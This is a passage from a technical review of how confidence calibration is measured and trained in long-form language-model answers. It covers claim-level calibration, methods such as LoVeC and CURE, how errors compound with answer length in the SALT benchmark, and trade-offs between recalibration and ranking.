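ECE(s) measures the gap between the model's confidence in grade s and how often answers deserve that grade. ECE-M ignores the distance between grades. If every answer deserves a 4 and the model gives that grade a confidence of 0.6, ECE-M is 0.4 whether the other 0.4 is on grade 5 or grade 0. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between the expected grade under the model's confidence and the expected true grade.

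Their third metric, selective F1, measures how well the model decides when to answer. The model answers only if its confidence that the answer reaches a certain quality, such as 80%, exceeds a threshold. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are good enough with the share of good enough answers that the model accepts.

The table gives averages over five models, including Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5. ASQA has factual questions that need long answers, and CNNDM has news articles to summarise.

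| Confidence method | ASQA: ECE-M | Correlation | Selective F1 | CNNDM: ECE-M | Correlation | Selective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.282 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.772 | −0.075 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no self-evaluation | 0.328 | 0.142 | 0.576 | 0.785 | 0.112 | 0.906 |
| Repeated self-grading | 0.290 | 0.163 | 0.585 | 0.152 | 0.192 | 0.920 |
| Average consistency | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.052 | 0.632 | 0.088 | 0.442 |
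| Pairwise consistency | 0.183 | 0.468 | 0.616 | 0.645 | 0.155 | 0.900 |

Pairwise consistency was clearly the best method on ASQA, but its calibration was poor on summaries, probably because two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot.

Sequence probability shows why one metric isn't enough. It is so close to zero for long answers that nearly all the confidence goes to the lowest grade. It contains almost no information about quality, yet its ECE-M on ASQA is the second best in the table. A method that always predicts grade 0 has an ECE-M of only 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25 if the true grades are spread evenly across four higher grades.

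Selective F1 has a different weakness, which is that a model can score well just by writing good answers. If 83% of a model's answers are good enough, accepting all of them gives an F1 of 0.91, even if its confidence scores are uninformative. GPT-3.5 had the highest selective F1 on every dataset but the worst ECE-M of the five models on ASQA.

A distribution over grades can show that the biography of Curie probably contains an error, but not that the error is in the year of her death. Locating the likely error requires a confidence for each fact.

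### From a biography to a calibration error

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) divides an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that one can judge true or false separately. A model is calibrated at this level if a share β of all claims with confidence β is true. Testing this takes four steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** A language model rewrites the biography as five statements, replacing "she" with "Marie Curie" so that each one makes sense alone.
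2. **Label them.** A fact-checking model compares each claim with evidence from sources such as Wikipedia.
3. **Score them.** The table below shows three ways to do this, with invented scores.
4. **Compute the ECE** over claims instead of answers.

| Claim about Marie Curie | Label | Token probability | Agreement | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | true | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
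| She was born in 1867 | true | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| She shared the 1903 physics prize | true | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| She won the 1911 chemistry prize | true | 0.92 | 0.7 | 0.96 |
| She died in 1943 | false | 0.93 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| **ECE, two bins** | | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Token probability combines the probabilities of the tokens that express the claim. It needs no extra samples, but it requires matching each rewritten claim to the right words in the original text. Agreement is the share of ten resampled biographies that support the claim. Three of the ten also gave 1943 as the year of death, so the agreement for that claim is 30%. The last method, P(True), uses the probability the model assigns to the claim being true.

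The ECE for agreement uses two bins, one for the four scores above 0.5 and one for the score of 0.3. The upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.875 and an accuracy of 1, and the lower bin has a confidence of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16. Agreement has the highest ECE of the three methods even though it gives the false claim by far the lowest confidence. Five claims are too few for a reliable ECE, so real tests pool the claims from hundreds of answers.

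The 1911 prize scores only 0.7 because three of the resampled biographies left it out, though none contradicted it. Its score would rise to 1.0 if we ignored omissions and divided the number of supporting samples by the number that either support or contradict the claim. But this could also raise the scores of invented claims. If the biography said that Curie collected violins, and one sample repeated this while nine didn't mention it, the confidence in that claim would rise from 0.1 to 1.0.

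### Errors in splitting and labelling

A claim can lose the context that gives it meaning. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) includes an example from a question about the series hydrogen, lithium, boron. The model wrote the claim "The series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table". A fact-checker can't assess this without knowing which series it refers to. In another example, the model reasoned that certain metal bands are known for fast tempos, but the extracted claim was that one of them probably recorded the fastest song. A label for that claim would reveal little about the original statement.

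Splitting too finely changes the results even if every label is right. Suppose the extractor adds five trivial claims, such as "Curie was a person" and "Curie received a prize", and agreement gives each a confidence of 1.0. The share of true claims rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the ECE falls from 0.16 to 0.08, although the biography and the model's confidence in the original claims are unchanged.

Labelling fails when the evidence doesn't mention a claim or is about a different person with the same name. A biography can even combine facts about two people, so that every claim is true of one of them but the text as a whole doesn't describe any real person.

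*Atomic Calibration* used GPT-4o to split answers into claims and to check those claims. Its authors compared the results with their own work on 30 samples and found an error rate of 6.4%, which includes missing claims, excessive splitting and wrong labels. They consider this manageable, but wrong labels distort measured calibration, and several of the calibration errors they report are no larger than 6.4%. Bias in model judges can add to the distortion.

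### Claim-level and whole-answer results

The *Atomic Calibration* study tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It used three datasets:

- Bios, which asks for biographies of 500 people
- LongFact, which has 1,140 questions on 38 topics
- WildHallu, which asks about 7,917 entities taken from real conversations with chatbots

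To measure agreement, the researchers had each model write 20 additional answers at temperature 1. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The researchers used the average confidence of an answer's claims as the confidence for the whole answer, and compared it with the share of those claims that were true.

| Confidence method | Bios: ECE, claims | ECE, answers | AUROC, claims | WildHallu: ECE, claims | ECE, answers | AUROC, claims |
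|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, claim alone | 0.326 | 0.272 | 0.745 | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.793 |
| True or false, with context | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.745 | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.835 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.711 | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.798 |
| Agreement | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.831 | 0.111 | 0.078 | 0.820 |
| Agreement, ignoring omissions | 0.374 | 0.358 | 0.642 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.654 |

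Ignoring omissions made agreement much worse, as the violin example would suggest. A detail that most samples leave out is apparently more likely to be false.

The paper's main finding is that models can look well calibrated on whole answers and still be poorly calibrated on individual claims. In the detailed results for the three smallest models, the ECE was higher for claims than for answers in 41 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and method. Averaging explains much of this. In the biography of Curie, the average agreement score is 0.76 and the share of true claims is 0.80. These differ by just 0.04 because too little confidence in the true claims cancels too much confidence in the false one.

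The paper also compares Brier scores, but these are weaker evidence. The square of an average error cannot exceed the average of the squared errors, so the Brier score of a single answer is at most the average Brier score of its claims. For the biography, the answer's score is (0.76 − 0.80)² = 0.0016, and the average over its claims is 0.04. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get a worse Brier score on claims than on whole answers, unless it was always certain.

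Splitting an answer into claims also improved calibration for the whole answer. For Llama 3 8B on Bios, asking whether the entire answer was true gave an ECE of 0.451, while asking about each claim separately and averaging the results gave 0.272. Part of this gain may come from the ambiguity that Huang and colleagues describe. A model asked whether a biography is true may estimate the chance that it has no errors, while the label is the share of its claims that are true.

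Larger models were better at rating their own claims. On Bios, the ECE of the 0-to-10 ratings fell from 0.268 for Llama 3 8B to 0.106 for the 70B version, and from 0.415 for Qwen2 7B to 0.114 for the 72B version. The ECE of agreement hardly changed with size and was 0.100 for both Llama models. Resampling may therefore have less of an advantage for large models, and it took about two and a half times as long as asking for ratings.

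### Combining two kinds of confidence

Agreement and self-assessment correlated only weakly over claims, so combining them can add information. *Atomic Calibration* starts from a weighted average of two confidences A and B:

C = αA + (1 − α)B

This average treats scores of 0 and 1 the same as scores of 0.4 and 0.6, although the methods disagree much more in the first case. The paper's "AdjustedAlpha" method replaces α with α + γ(B − A), where γ is a small constant. Multiplying this out gives

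C′ = C − γ(B − A)²

The method therefore subtracts a penalty for disagreement. With equal weights and γ = 0.1, scores of 0 and 1 give 0.40, while scores of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.496.

For Llama 3 8B on Bios, the ECE was 0.100 for agreement, 0.268 for the model's ratings, 0.109 for the weighted average and 0.041 for AdjustedAlpha. The ranking of claims improved less, from an AUROC of 0.844 for the weighted average to 0.852 for AdjustedAlpha. For the smallest Mistral and Qwen2 models, the AUROCs of these two methods differed by at most 0.004 on any dataset. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore comes from using two kinds of evidence, and the penalty mainly corrects overconfidence. Combining two methods of the same kind, such as two ways of asking the model, didn't help.

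The researchers also divided each answer's claims, in order, into five equal groups. When they asked the model about its claims, its confidence fell from the start of the answer to the end. Agreement among samples was lowest in the middle. They suggest that answers often open and close with general statements that many samples repeat, such as that a person is famous. The middle has more specific facts, and each sample may choose different ones, so low agreement there can reflect the choice of facts as well as doubt.

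### Long answers that lead to one result

Some long answers don't need splitting, because the reader may care only about the final result, such as the number at the end of a physics solution that runs to thousands of tokens. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, which first appeared as *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, tests this situation with 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. Average response lengths ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions.

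The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and extracted the conclusion of each one. For multiple-choice questions, the models judged every option separately as right or wrong, explaining their reasoning. The benchmark then compared four confidence scores on the same responses:

- a probability of being right that the model states afterwards
- P(True) for the model's own answer
- claim-conditioned probability
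- answer consistency, the share of responses that reach the same conclusion

Only answer consistency was well calibrated. Stated probabilities clustered at a few high values and, for instruction-tuned models, showed no correlation with accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions. The consistency result extends the evidence for semantic confidence to long reasoning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* had found base models underconfident in long reasoning, but the new benchmark tested only instruction-tuned and reasoning models on this task.

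One of its summary measures is easy to misread because it only correlates each bin's confidence with the bin's accuracy. A score that is always twice the true accuracy still gets a perfect correlation of 1. The calibration plots are better evidence because they show the size of the error.

A separate test measured the probability that models assigned to a single answer letter. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all of it on one option, whether or not that option was correct. Confidence that barely varies can't identify errors, even if its ECE is low. Some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, compared several options in their reasoning and spread the probability more widely.

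The benchmark excludes methods that score individual claims. It counts a response with a false step as correct if the final number is correct. That suits a physics problem but not a biography, whose claims don't lead up to a final result.

### Training models to write their confidence

Scoring claims after the model has written them takes additional samples or calls to another model. An alternative is to train the model to express its confidence as it writes. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines a text as linguistically calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, if a biography gives a 30% chance that Curie died in 1943, a reader later asked for the year can assign 1943 a probability of 30% instead of treating it as certain.

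The training uses reinforcement learning to reward texts that lead readers to calibrated forecasts. The paper reports that readers' forecasts were better calibrated than with other fine-tuned models, and that the improvement carried over to biographies. This objective doesn't require splitting the text into claims, because the reader's questions determine which parts matter. But the method depends on how well the readers used in training represent real ones.

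*LoVeC* uses a number from 0 to 10 for each sentence, because phrases such as "I believe" are hard for a program to use. A fact-checking model gives sentence i a factuality score f_i between 0 and 1, and the model's stated confidence, divided by 10, is c_i. For an answer of n sentences, the main part of the reward is

r = λ · (1/n) Σ_i [1 + (f_i ln c_i + (1 − f_i) ln(1 − c_i)) / R_max]

where λ and R_max set the scale. For any sentence, the reward is highest when c_i = f_i. If f_i is 0.8, the logarithmic loss is 0.50 at a confidence of 0.8, 0.54 at 0.9 and 0.93 at 0.99. Being nearly certain is therefore much more costly than being slightly overconfident.

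This reward doesn't penalise false statements. A false sentence with a confidence near zero gets the same reward as a true sentence with a confidence near one, and both get a higher reward than a half-true sentence with a confidence of 0.5. *LoVeC* adds smaller rewards for informative and correctly formatted text, and reports that answer length and factuality stayed about the same after training.

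The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 80% of the WildHallu entities and compared two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and DPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to a question and favours those with higher rewards than the rest. DPO used pairs of answers with identical sentences but different scores. The preferred answer had the fact-checker's scores, and the rejected one had random wrong scores. The table shows the results for Llama when the text was fixed and the model only added the scores.

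| Method | WildHallu: ECE-M | Rank correlation | Bios: ECE-M | Rank correlation | PopQA: ECE-M | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.060 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.012 | 0.237 | 0.049 |
| LUQ (agreement between samples) | 0.215 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.638 | 0.232 | 0.625 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.152 | 0.511 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.259 | 0.527 |
| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.570 | 0.042 | 0.647 | 0.062 | 0.628 |
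| DPO | 0.050 | 0.604 | 0.073 | 0.656 | 0.017 | 0.631 |

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the calibration error, including on Bios and PopQA, which weren't used in training. But the trained model ranked sentences only slightly better than LUQ, which had no labelled examples to learn the scale from. Rescaling LUQ's scores on the same training data might therefore have closed much of the calibration gap. The trained model's clearer advantage is speed, since adding scores while writing was about 20 times faster than LUQ. Combining the two methods raised the rank correlation by about 5 percentage points.

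A sentence-level score can still hide an error. The second sentence of the biography makes two claims about Nobel prizes, and a confidence of 5 could mean that both are doubtful or that one is certainly wrong.

### CURE and its three training stages

CURE, the system that Liu and Wang introduce in *Think Through Uncertainty*, works with claims. The model first reasons about a question, then writes a list of claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. A final step turns the claims into ordinary text. At that point, the system drops every claim with a confidence below 0.8 and prints the confidences of the rest. Training has three stages:

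1. **Format.** Supervised fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples teaches the model to write claims with confidences. Another language model has corrected these to be high for supported claims, moderate for unclear ones and low for unsupported ones. GRPO then rewards relevant claims that a checker can verify and that match the model's reasoning.
2. **Calibration.** DPO compares two versions of an answer with the same claims, one with the model's original confidences and one with corrected confidences.
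3. **Accuracy.** GRPO rewards each answer by Σ_k (z_k − 0.6), where z_k is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Answers that break the format rules get −1. The reward acts only on the words of the claims, so it shouldn't disturb the confidences.

The GRPO and DPO stages use 4,000 prompts. Liu and Wang separated calibration from accuracy because training both at once led to overconfidence. When they used a joint reward of z + 1 − (z − p)² − 0.6 for a claim with confidence p, about 95% of the resulting confidences were above 0.9.

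If 85% of claims are true, lowering every confidence from 1 to 0.85 raises the average reward by only 0.02 per claim. Replacing a false claim with a true one, both at full confidence, raises that claim's reward by 2. GRPO compares whole answers with different claims, so differences in accuracy easily outweigh differences in calibration. *LoVeC* did get good calibration from GRPO, but its main reward left out accuracy.

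Liu and Wang tested CURE with Llama 3.1 8B. L2RF is an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning to give accurate, detailed and relevant answers. LitCab adjusts the base model's token probabilities. The base model's confidence in each claim comes from its token probabilities.

| Method | LongFact: accuracy | AUROC | Biography: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.5% | 0.591 | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
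| LitCab | 74.5% | 0.601 | 45.7% | 0.125 | 0.693 |
| L2RF | 79.4% | – | 47.1% | – | – |
| CURE, after fine-tuning | 85.1% | 0.655 | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| CURE, after format training | 83.7% | 0.598 | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| CURE, after calibration | 89.8% | 0.656 | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| CURE, after all stages | 90.2% | 0.669 | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

The abstract's two headline figures are relative improvements over different baselines. Accuracy on biographies is 39.9% better than with L2RF, rising from 47.1% to 65.9%, or 18.8 percentage points. AUROC on FactBench, a set of questions that often lead to false answers, is 16.0% higher than with LitCab, rising from 0.575 to 0.667. At an AUROC of 0.667, a false claim gets a higher confidence than a true one about a third of the time.

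On biographies, where the accuracy gain was largest, CURE's confidences were worse than the base model's by both ECE and AUROC. Liu and Wang attribute this to the base model's low accuracy, which matches its uniformly low confidence. That could explain the difference in ECE but not the difference in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence.

### Better confidence or fewer claims

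CURE's accuracy is the share of claims that are true, so a model can raise it without learning new facts. If half of a biography's 20 claims are true, dropping one true claim and five false ones raises accuracy from 50% to 64%. Accuracy on biographies rose from 49.2% to 64.7% during the calibration stage, which used pairs with the same claims and so could teach few new facts. The simplest explanation is that more of the false claims fell below the 0.8 threshold and were dropped.

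The accuracy stage also encourages the model to omit claims. A true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true is above 60%. A model that maximizes this reward will leave out claims it rates as less likely than that, even before the threshold removes any.

Liu and Wang address the concern by measuring recall, the share of expected facts that an answer includes, on a separate benchmark, FactRBench. CURE's recall stayed competitive with the base model's, which is good evidence that CURE doesn't reach high accuracy just by writing little. But dropping false claims doesn't reduce recall, so we can't tell from this result whether the model has learned more facts or only omits its errors. Liu and Wang also don't report recall for the biographies.

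The two explanations overlap, because leaving out the right claims requires useful confidence estimates. Omitting claims at random would lower recall without changing accuracy. Liu and Wang tried thresholds from 0 to 0.8 and report that CURE beat the base model and L2RF in every viable setting, so filtering at the end is probably not the whole explanation.

A fairer comparison would let the baselines drop claims too. The base model's token probabilities ranked claims about biographies slightly better than CURE's confidences did, so filtering by them should also raise the base model's accuracy. *Atomic Calibration* tested a related method that requires no training. The method samples five answers to each question, keeps the high-confidence claims and has a language model combine them into a new answer. On Bios, the share of true claims rose from 0.475 to 0.501 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.502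 to 0.575 for Qwen2 7B. These gains are much smaller than CURE's, but the two papers used different models and fact-checkers. Counting the true and false claims per answer after each stage of CURE, with and without the threshold, would show how much of its gain comes from omitting claims.

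## How errors and confidence change as an answer gets longer

A model predicts each token from the preceding text, including what it has already written. If it has wrongly written that Marie Curie died in 1943, it may go on to describe her work during the Second World War. A longer answer can therefore be less likely to be right, because early errors can lead to later ones. Its probability score also falls with length, even without errors, because more token probabilities are multiplied together.

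Even unrelated errors add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to one half:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

H is 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 steps when p = 0.999. The formula assumes that a mistake doesn't affect the accuracy of later steps.

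### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption by having models keep a running total. The prompt contained a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model got one word and had to add its number to the total. The researchers checked each update against the model's previous total, so one wrong total didn't make later updates count as wrong. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors.

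Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones in which a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, which is an effect of length alone. Adding errors to the history lowered their accuracy further. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so a history full of errors makes another error likely.

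Earlier errors didn't affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before each turn, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers, so they probably worked out each update from scratch.

### SALT: long answers with exact labels

Amit and colleagues presented SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target) at ICML 2026. A program generates each question and its one right answer, so the labels don't depend on a fallible judge. The main results cover six tasks.

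| Task | What the model has to write | Units |
|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The partner of each letter in a sequence (A with T, C with G) | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | Every product of an entry in one matrix and an entry in another | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | The truth values that follow from a set of formulas | 8,410 |
| Words collection | All the words of one kind in a passage, such as animals, in order | 6,000 |
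| Code | The output of a Python function | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product | 863 |

Amit and colleagues tested 55 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They counted a unit as correct if it exactly matched the unit at the same position in the reference. On average, only 37.8% of the units models wrote for DNA translation were correct, even though the task needs no knowledge of biology.

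Matching by position can make one omission look like many errors. For the sequence ACGTAC, the right answer is TGCATG. If a model skips the second letter and writes TCATG, only the first letter is in the right place, although the model translated every letter it wrote correctly. When the researchers used an algorithm that allows for skipped units, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They kept position matching for their main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error.

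In the original answers, when 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. This doesn't prove that errors cause more errors, because a hard question can produce mistakes throughout, and a skipped unit puts everything after it out of place.

### Corrupting and repairing the earlier text

To remove the effect of question difficulty, Amit and colleagues ran an experiment on DNA translation:

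1. Take a model's original answer and choose a target position in it.
2. Make several edited copies of the text before the target. Some edits replace wrong units with right ones, and others replace right units with random wrong ones.
3. Have the model write the target unit again after each copy.
4. Score the result as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtract the score for the unedited text.

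The model, the question and the position stay the same in each comparison. DNA translation suits this design because each correct letter depends only on the input, so editing the earlier part of the answer never changes which letter is correct at that position.

The table summarises 51,260 trials, of which 4,910 used unedited text. Each slope is the change in the probability that the target unit is correct when the share of correct earlier units rises from 0 to 1.

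| Earlier text | Slope | Slope, adjusted for the other row | Average effect of repairs | Average effect of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the target | 0.42 | 0.37 | +0.12 | −0.23 |
| The last ten units | 0.29 | 0.19 | +0.06 | −0.24 |

Amit and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the whole preceding text matters more than that of the last ten units. This is true when comparing the share of correct units in each, but a single recent error probably does more harm than a single older one. If 100 units come before the target and the adjusted slopes are linear, an error among the first 90 lowers the overall share by 0.01 and the chance of a correct target by 0.4 percentage points. An error among the last ten also lowers the recent share by 0.1, so the chance falls by 2.3 points in total. The older text matters more overall because it contains many more units.

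Corrupting the text hurt more than repairing it helped. The researchers caution that random wrong letters at random positions may not act like a model's natural mistakes. Besides removing bad examples, a repair can realign the text with the input after a skipped letter, which makes the next letter easier to find. Some of the effect may therefore come from models losing track of their position in the input. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) partly supports this explanation. In its tests, inserting blocks of text harmed a running counter far more than it harmed the processing at each step.

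The effect of length is less certain because Amit and colleagues didn't vary length experimentally. They estimated its effect by comparing target positions while adjusting for the correctness of the earlier text. The chance that a unit was correct fell by 0.43 as answers got longer, and 95% of this drop occurred by about 67 units (95% confidence interval 54 to 72). They describe length as a limited burden and the correctness of earlier text as the main influence on later errors.

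Their own estimates make length look more important than that. After perfectly correct text, the predicted chance that a unit is right starts at 0.92 and falls by about 0.69 at the longest lengths. After entirely wrong text, it starts at 0.25 and falls by about 0.23. In long answers, the predicted chance is therefore only about 0.2 higher after perfect text than after entirely wrong text, a much smaller difference than the 0.69 drop with length. The effect may level off partly because a probability can't fall below zero. These predictions come from a regression and may be unreliable for combinations that are rare in the data, such as a long answer with no errors.

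Reasoning models in SALT seemed as vulnerable to earlier errors as other models, unlike those in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. But the SALT comparison used the models' original answers, so difficult questions could explain the result. Models in the running-total task could also reason before every turn, whereas a model in SALT finishes reasoning before it writes its final answer.

### Confidence from the first unit to the last

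Accuracy falls over the course of an answer, but token probabilities don't fall enough to match. Amit and colleagues used the mean token probability as the confidence in each unit and found an ECE of roughly 0.2 near the beginning of answers and above 0.5 near the end. For example, a model would show this pattern if its confidence stayed at 0.9 while its accuracy fell from 0.7 to 0.4. Skipped units probably contribute to the rise in ECE. A model that has skipped a letter can translate the rest with justified confidence, but the strict labels mark most of those letters wrong.

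Confidence was also poor at locating errors within an answer. The usual AUROC can hide this weakness because it pools units from many answers. Suppose an easy answer has nine right units out of ten, all with a confidence of 0.9, and a hard answer has one right unit out of ten, all with a confidence of 0.2. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but the AUROC within each answer is 0.5. Confidence identifies the bad answer but not which of its units are wrong. In SALT, the AUROC within single answers was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models.

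When pooled across answers, scores for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, ranked better than scores for single units. The difference was small for DNA translation and much larger for words collection. Amit and colleagues don't claim to have a full explanation.

The sum of log probabilities ranked units and lines better than any other score. This fits the earlier argument about length, because SALT accepts only one wording. Scores based on token probabilities also beat verbalised confidence on calibration and ranking.

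### When recalibration harms the ranking

Binned recalibration turns a score, such as the sum of logs, into a confidence. It divides the range of scores into equal intervals and replaces each score with the share of labelled examples in its interval that were right. In SALT, it gave the lowest ECE but reduced the AUROC. The example below uses invented scores and two bins, one above 0.5 and one below, and for simplicity it fits and tests the bins on the same six units.

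| Unit | Label | Original score | After binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 2 | right | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | right | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| **ECE** | | 0.10 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Binning corrects the average confidence in each interval but erases the differences inside it, including the one between units 2 and 3. If a higher bin happens to have lower accuracy than the bin below it, binning also reverses the order of their scores.

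Binning also reversed the trend in ECE along the answer. The ECE was high at the start, then quickly dropped and stayed low, probably because each bin uses the average accuracy over all positions, which is too low for the early units.

The two alternatives that Amit and colleagues tested preserve the ranking better but don't use correctness labels. One stretches the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1. The other subtracts the average score, divides by the standard deviation and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The resulting confidences average about 0.5, so a model that gets 90% of units right will have an ECE of around 0.4. The conflict between calibration and ranking is therefore partly due to the choice of methods. Fitting the sigmoid's slope and offset to labelled examples would correct the average score and keep the scores in the same order. A system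 can also use the original score for ranking and show users the binned one.

The researchers report each metric using the recalibration method that does best on it, so a model's good ECE and good AUROC may come from different confidence scores.

### Why reasoning improves calibration but not ranking

Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models that differ only in whether they use chain of thought or were trained to reason. Reasoning improved accuracy and ECE but worsened the ranking of answers by confidence (AUROC). The size of the changes in ECE and AUROC is unclear. The main text reports a 60.8% improvement in ECE and a 23.3% loss in AUROC, while an appendix reports typical changes of about 16% and 5% for reasoning models. Both report an accuracy gain of about 78%. In the appendix, also prompting reasoning models to use chain of thought left accuracy about the same but increased the AUROC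 loss to 11.6%.

Higher accuracy can lower ECE by itself. If a model's confidence stays at 0.9 while its accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2 even though its confidence is no more informative. To test this explanation, the researchers used mediation analysis to split the effect of reasoning on ECE into a part that acts through accuracy and a part that doesn't. They estimated a change of −0.100 through accuracy and +0.005 by other routes (95% confidence interval −0.026 to 0.049). They conclude that reasoning improves calibration only by making models more accurate.

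The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The analysis assumes a straight-line relation between accuracy and ECE, but Amit and colleagues also found that ECE falls until accuracy reaches 0.6 and then rises. A related check included only nine reasoning models, whose ECE was on average 0.039 higher than expected from their accuracy (p = 0.052), so reasoning may even make calibration slightly worse at a given level of accuracy.

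The loss in ranking has at least two possible causes. SALT scores only the final answer, which a model may largely copy from its reasoning, and copied tokens can have probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was right. Reasoning may also correct the errors that were easiest to detect. Suppose a model makes 50 errors, of which 40 have lower confidence than any right answer and 10 have confidence scores distributed like those of right answers, so the AUROC is 0.90. If reasoning removes 30 of the low-confidence errors, the AUROC falls to 0.75, although the model makes fewer errors and the remaining ones are as easy to detect as before.

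The improvement in ECE does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that chain of thought breaks the semantic calibration of base models, because the two studies measure different kinds of confidence. Semantic confidence reflects uncertainty about which answer the reasoning will reach, whereas SALT uses the probability of the final tokens after the reasoning. Those tokens may have a probability of 0.99 in every sample, even if the samples reach different answers. SALT also tested post-trained models and graded each unit, while the earlier study graded the most common answer.

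### Using confidence at each step of the reasoning

A model may assign high probabilities to its final tokens even if it assigned lower ones earlier. *Confidence over Time*, from January 2026, divides a reasoning trace into steps and takes the mean token probability of each. It then looks for patterns in these values using signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a quantity changes over time.

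One such pattern is "confidence always stays above 0.7". A trace's robustness is the margin by which it satisfies the pattern, which here is its lowest step confidence minus 0.7. The two invented traces below have the same mean confidence, but only one satisfies the pattern.

| Step confidences | Mean | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.84 | +0.14 |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.10 |

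The method searches labelled traces for patterns typical of right or wrong answers. It converts each pattern's robustness ρ into a confidence using a sigmoid of αρ + β, where α and β are fitted. A small network adjusts the thresholds for each question. Patterns typical of wrong answers were more alike across tasks than those typical of right answers, and they transferred better to new tasks.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on questions about cause and effect (CLadder), varied reasoning puzzles (BBH) and maths questions from Chinese university entrance exams (GAOKAO-Math).

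| Method | CLadder: ECE | Brier | BBH: ECE | Brier | Maths: ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.339 | 0.354 | 0.150 | 0.177 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.217 | 0.146 | 0.165 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.223 | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.227 | 0.091 | 0.143 |
| Temporal logic | 0.035 | 0.172 | 0.052 | 0.224 | 0.109 | 0.154 |

The temporal-logic method did best on CLadder. On BBH it had by far the lowest ECE, but self-evaluation had a slightly better Brier score. In a test of how many patterns to use, the AUROC was only about 0.61 to 0.62, so the method seems better at correcting the overall level of confidence than at separating right answers from wrong ones. Part of its advantage in ECE may come from being fitted to labelled answers, since the mean token probability apparently wasn't. A fairer comparison would recalibrate the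 mean token probability on the same labels.

All the questions were multiple-choice or had two possible answers. The method has not yet been tested on open-ended text, where it is harder to divide an answer into steps and to label it.

### From exact answers to essays and advice

SALT is a good model for tasks such as copying records or filling in a table, where every item is required and has one right value. But an essay writer can choose what to include. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect of length in prose. When GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people, 94.5% of its factual claims were true at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500.

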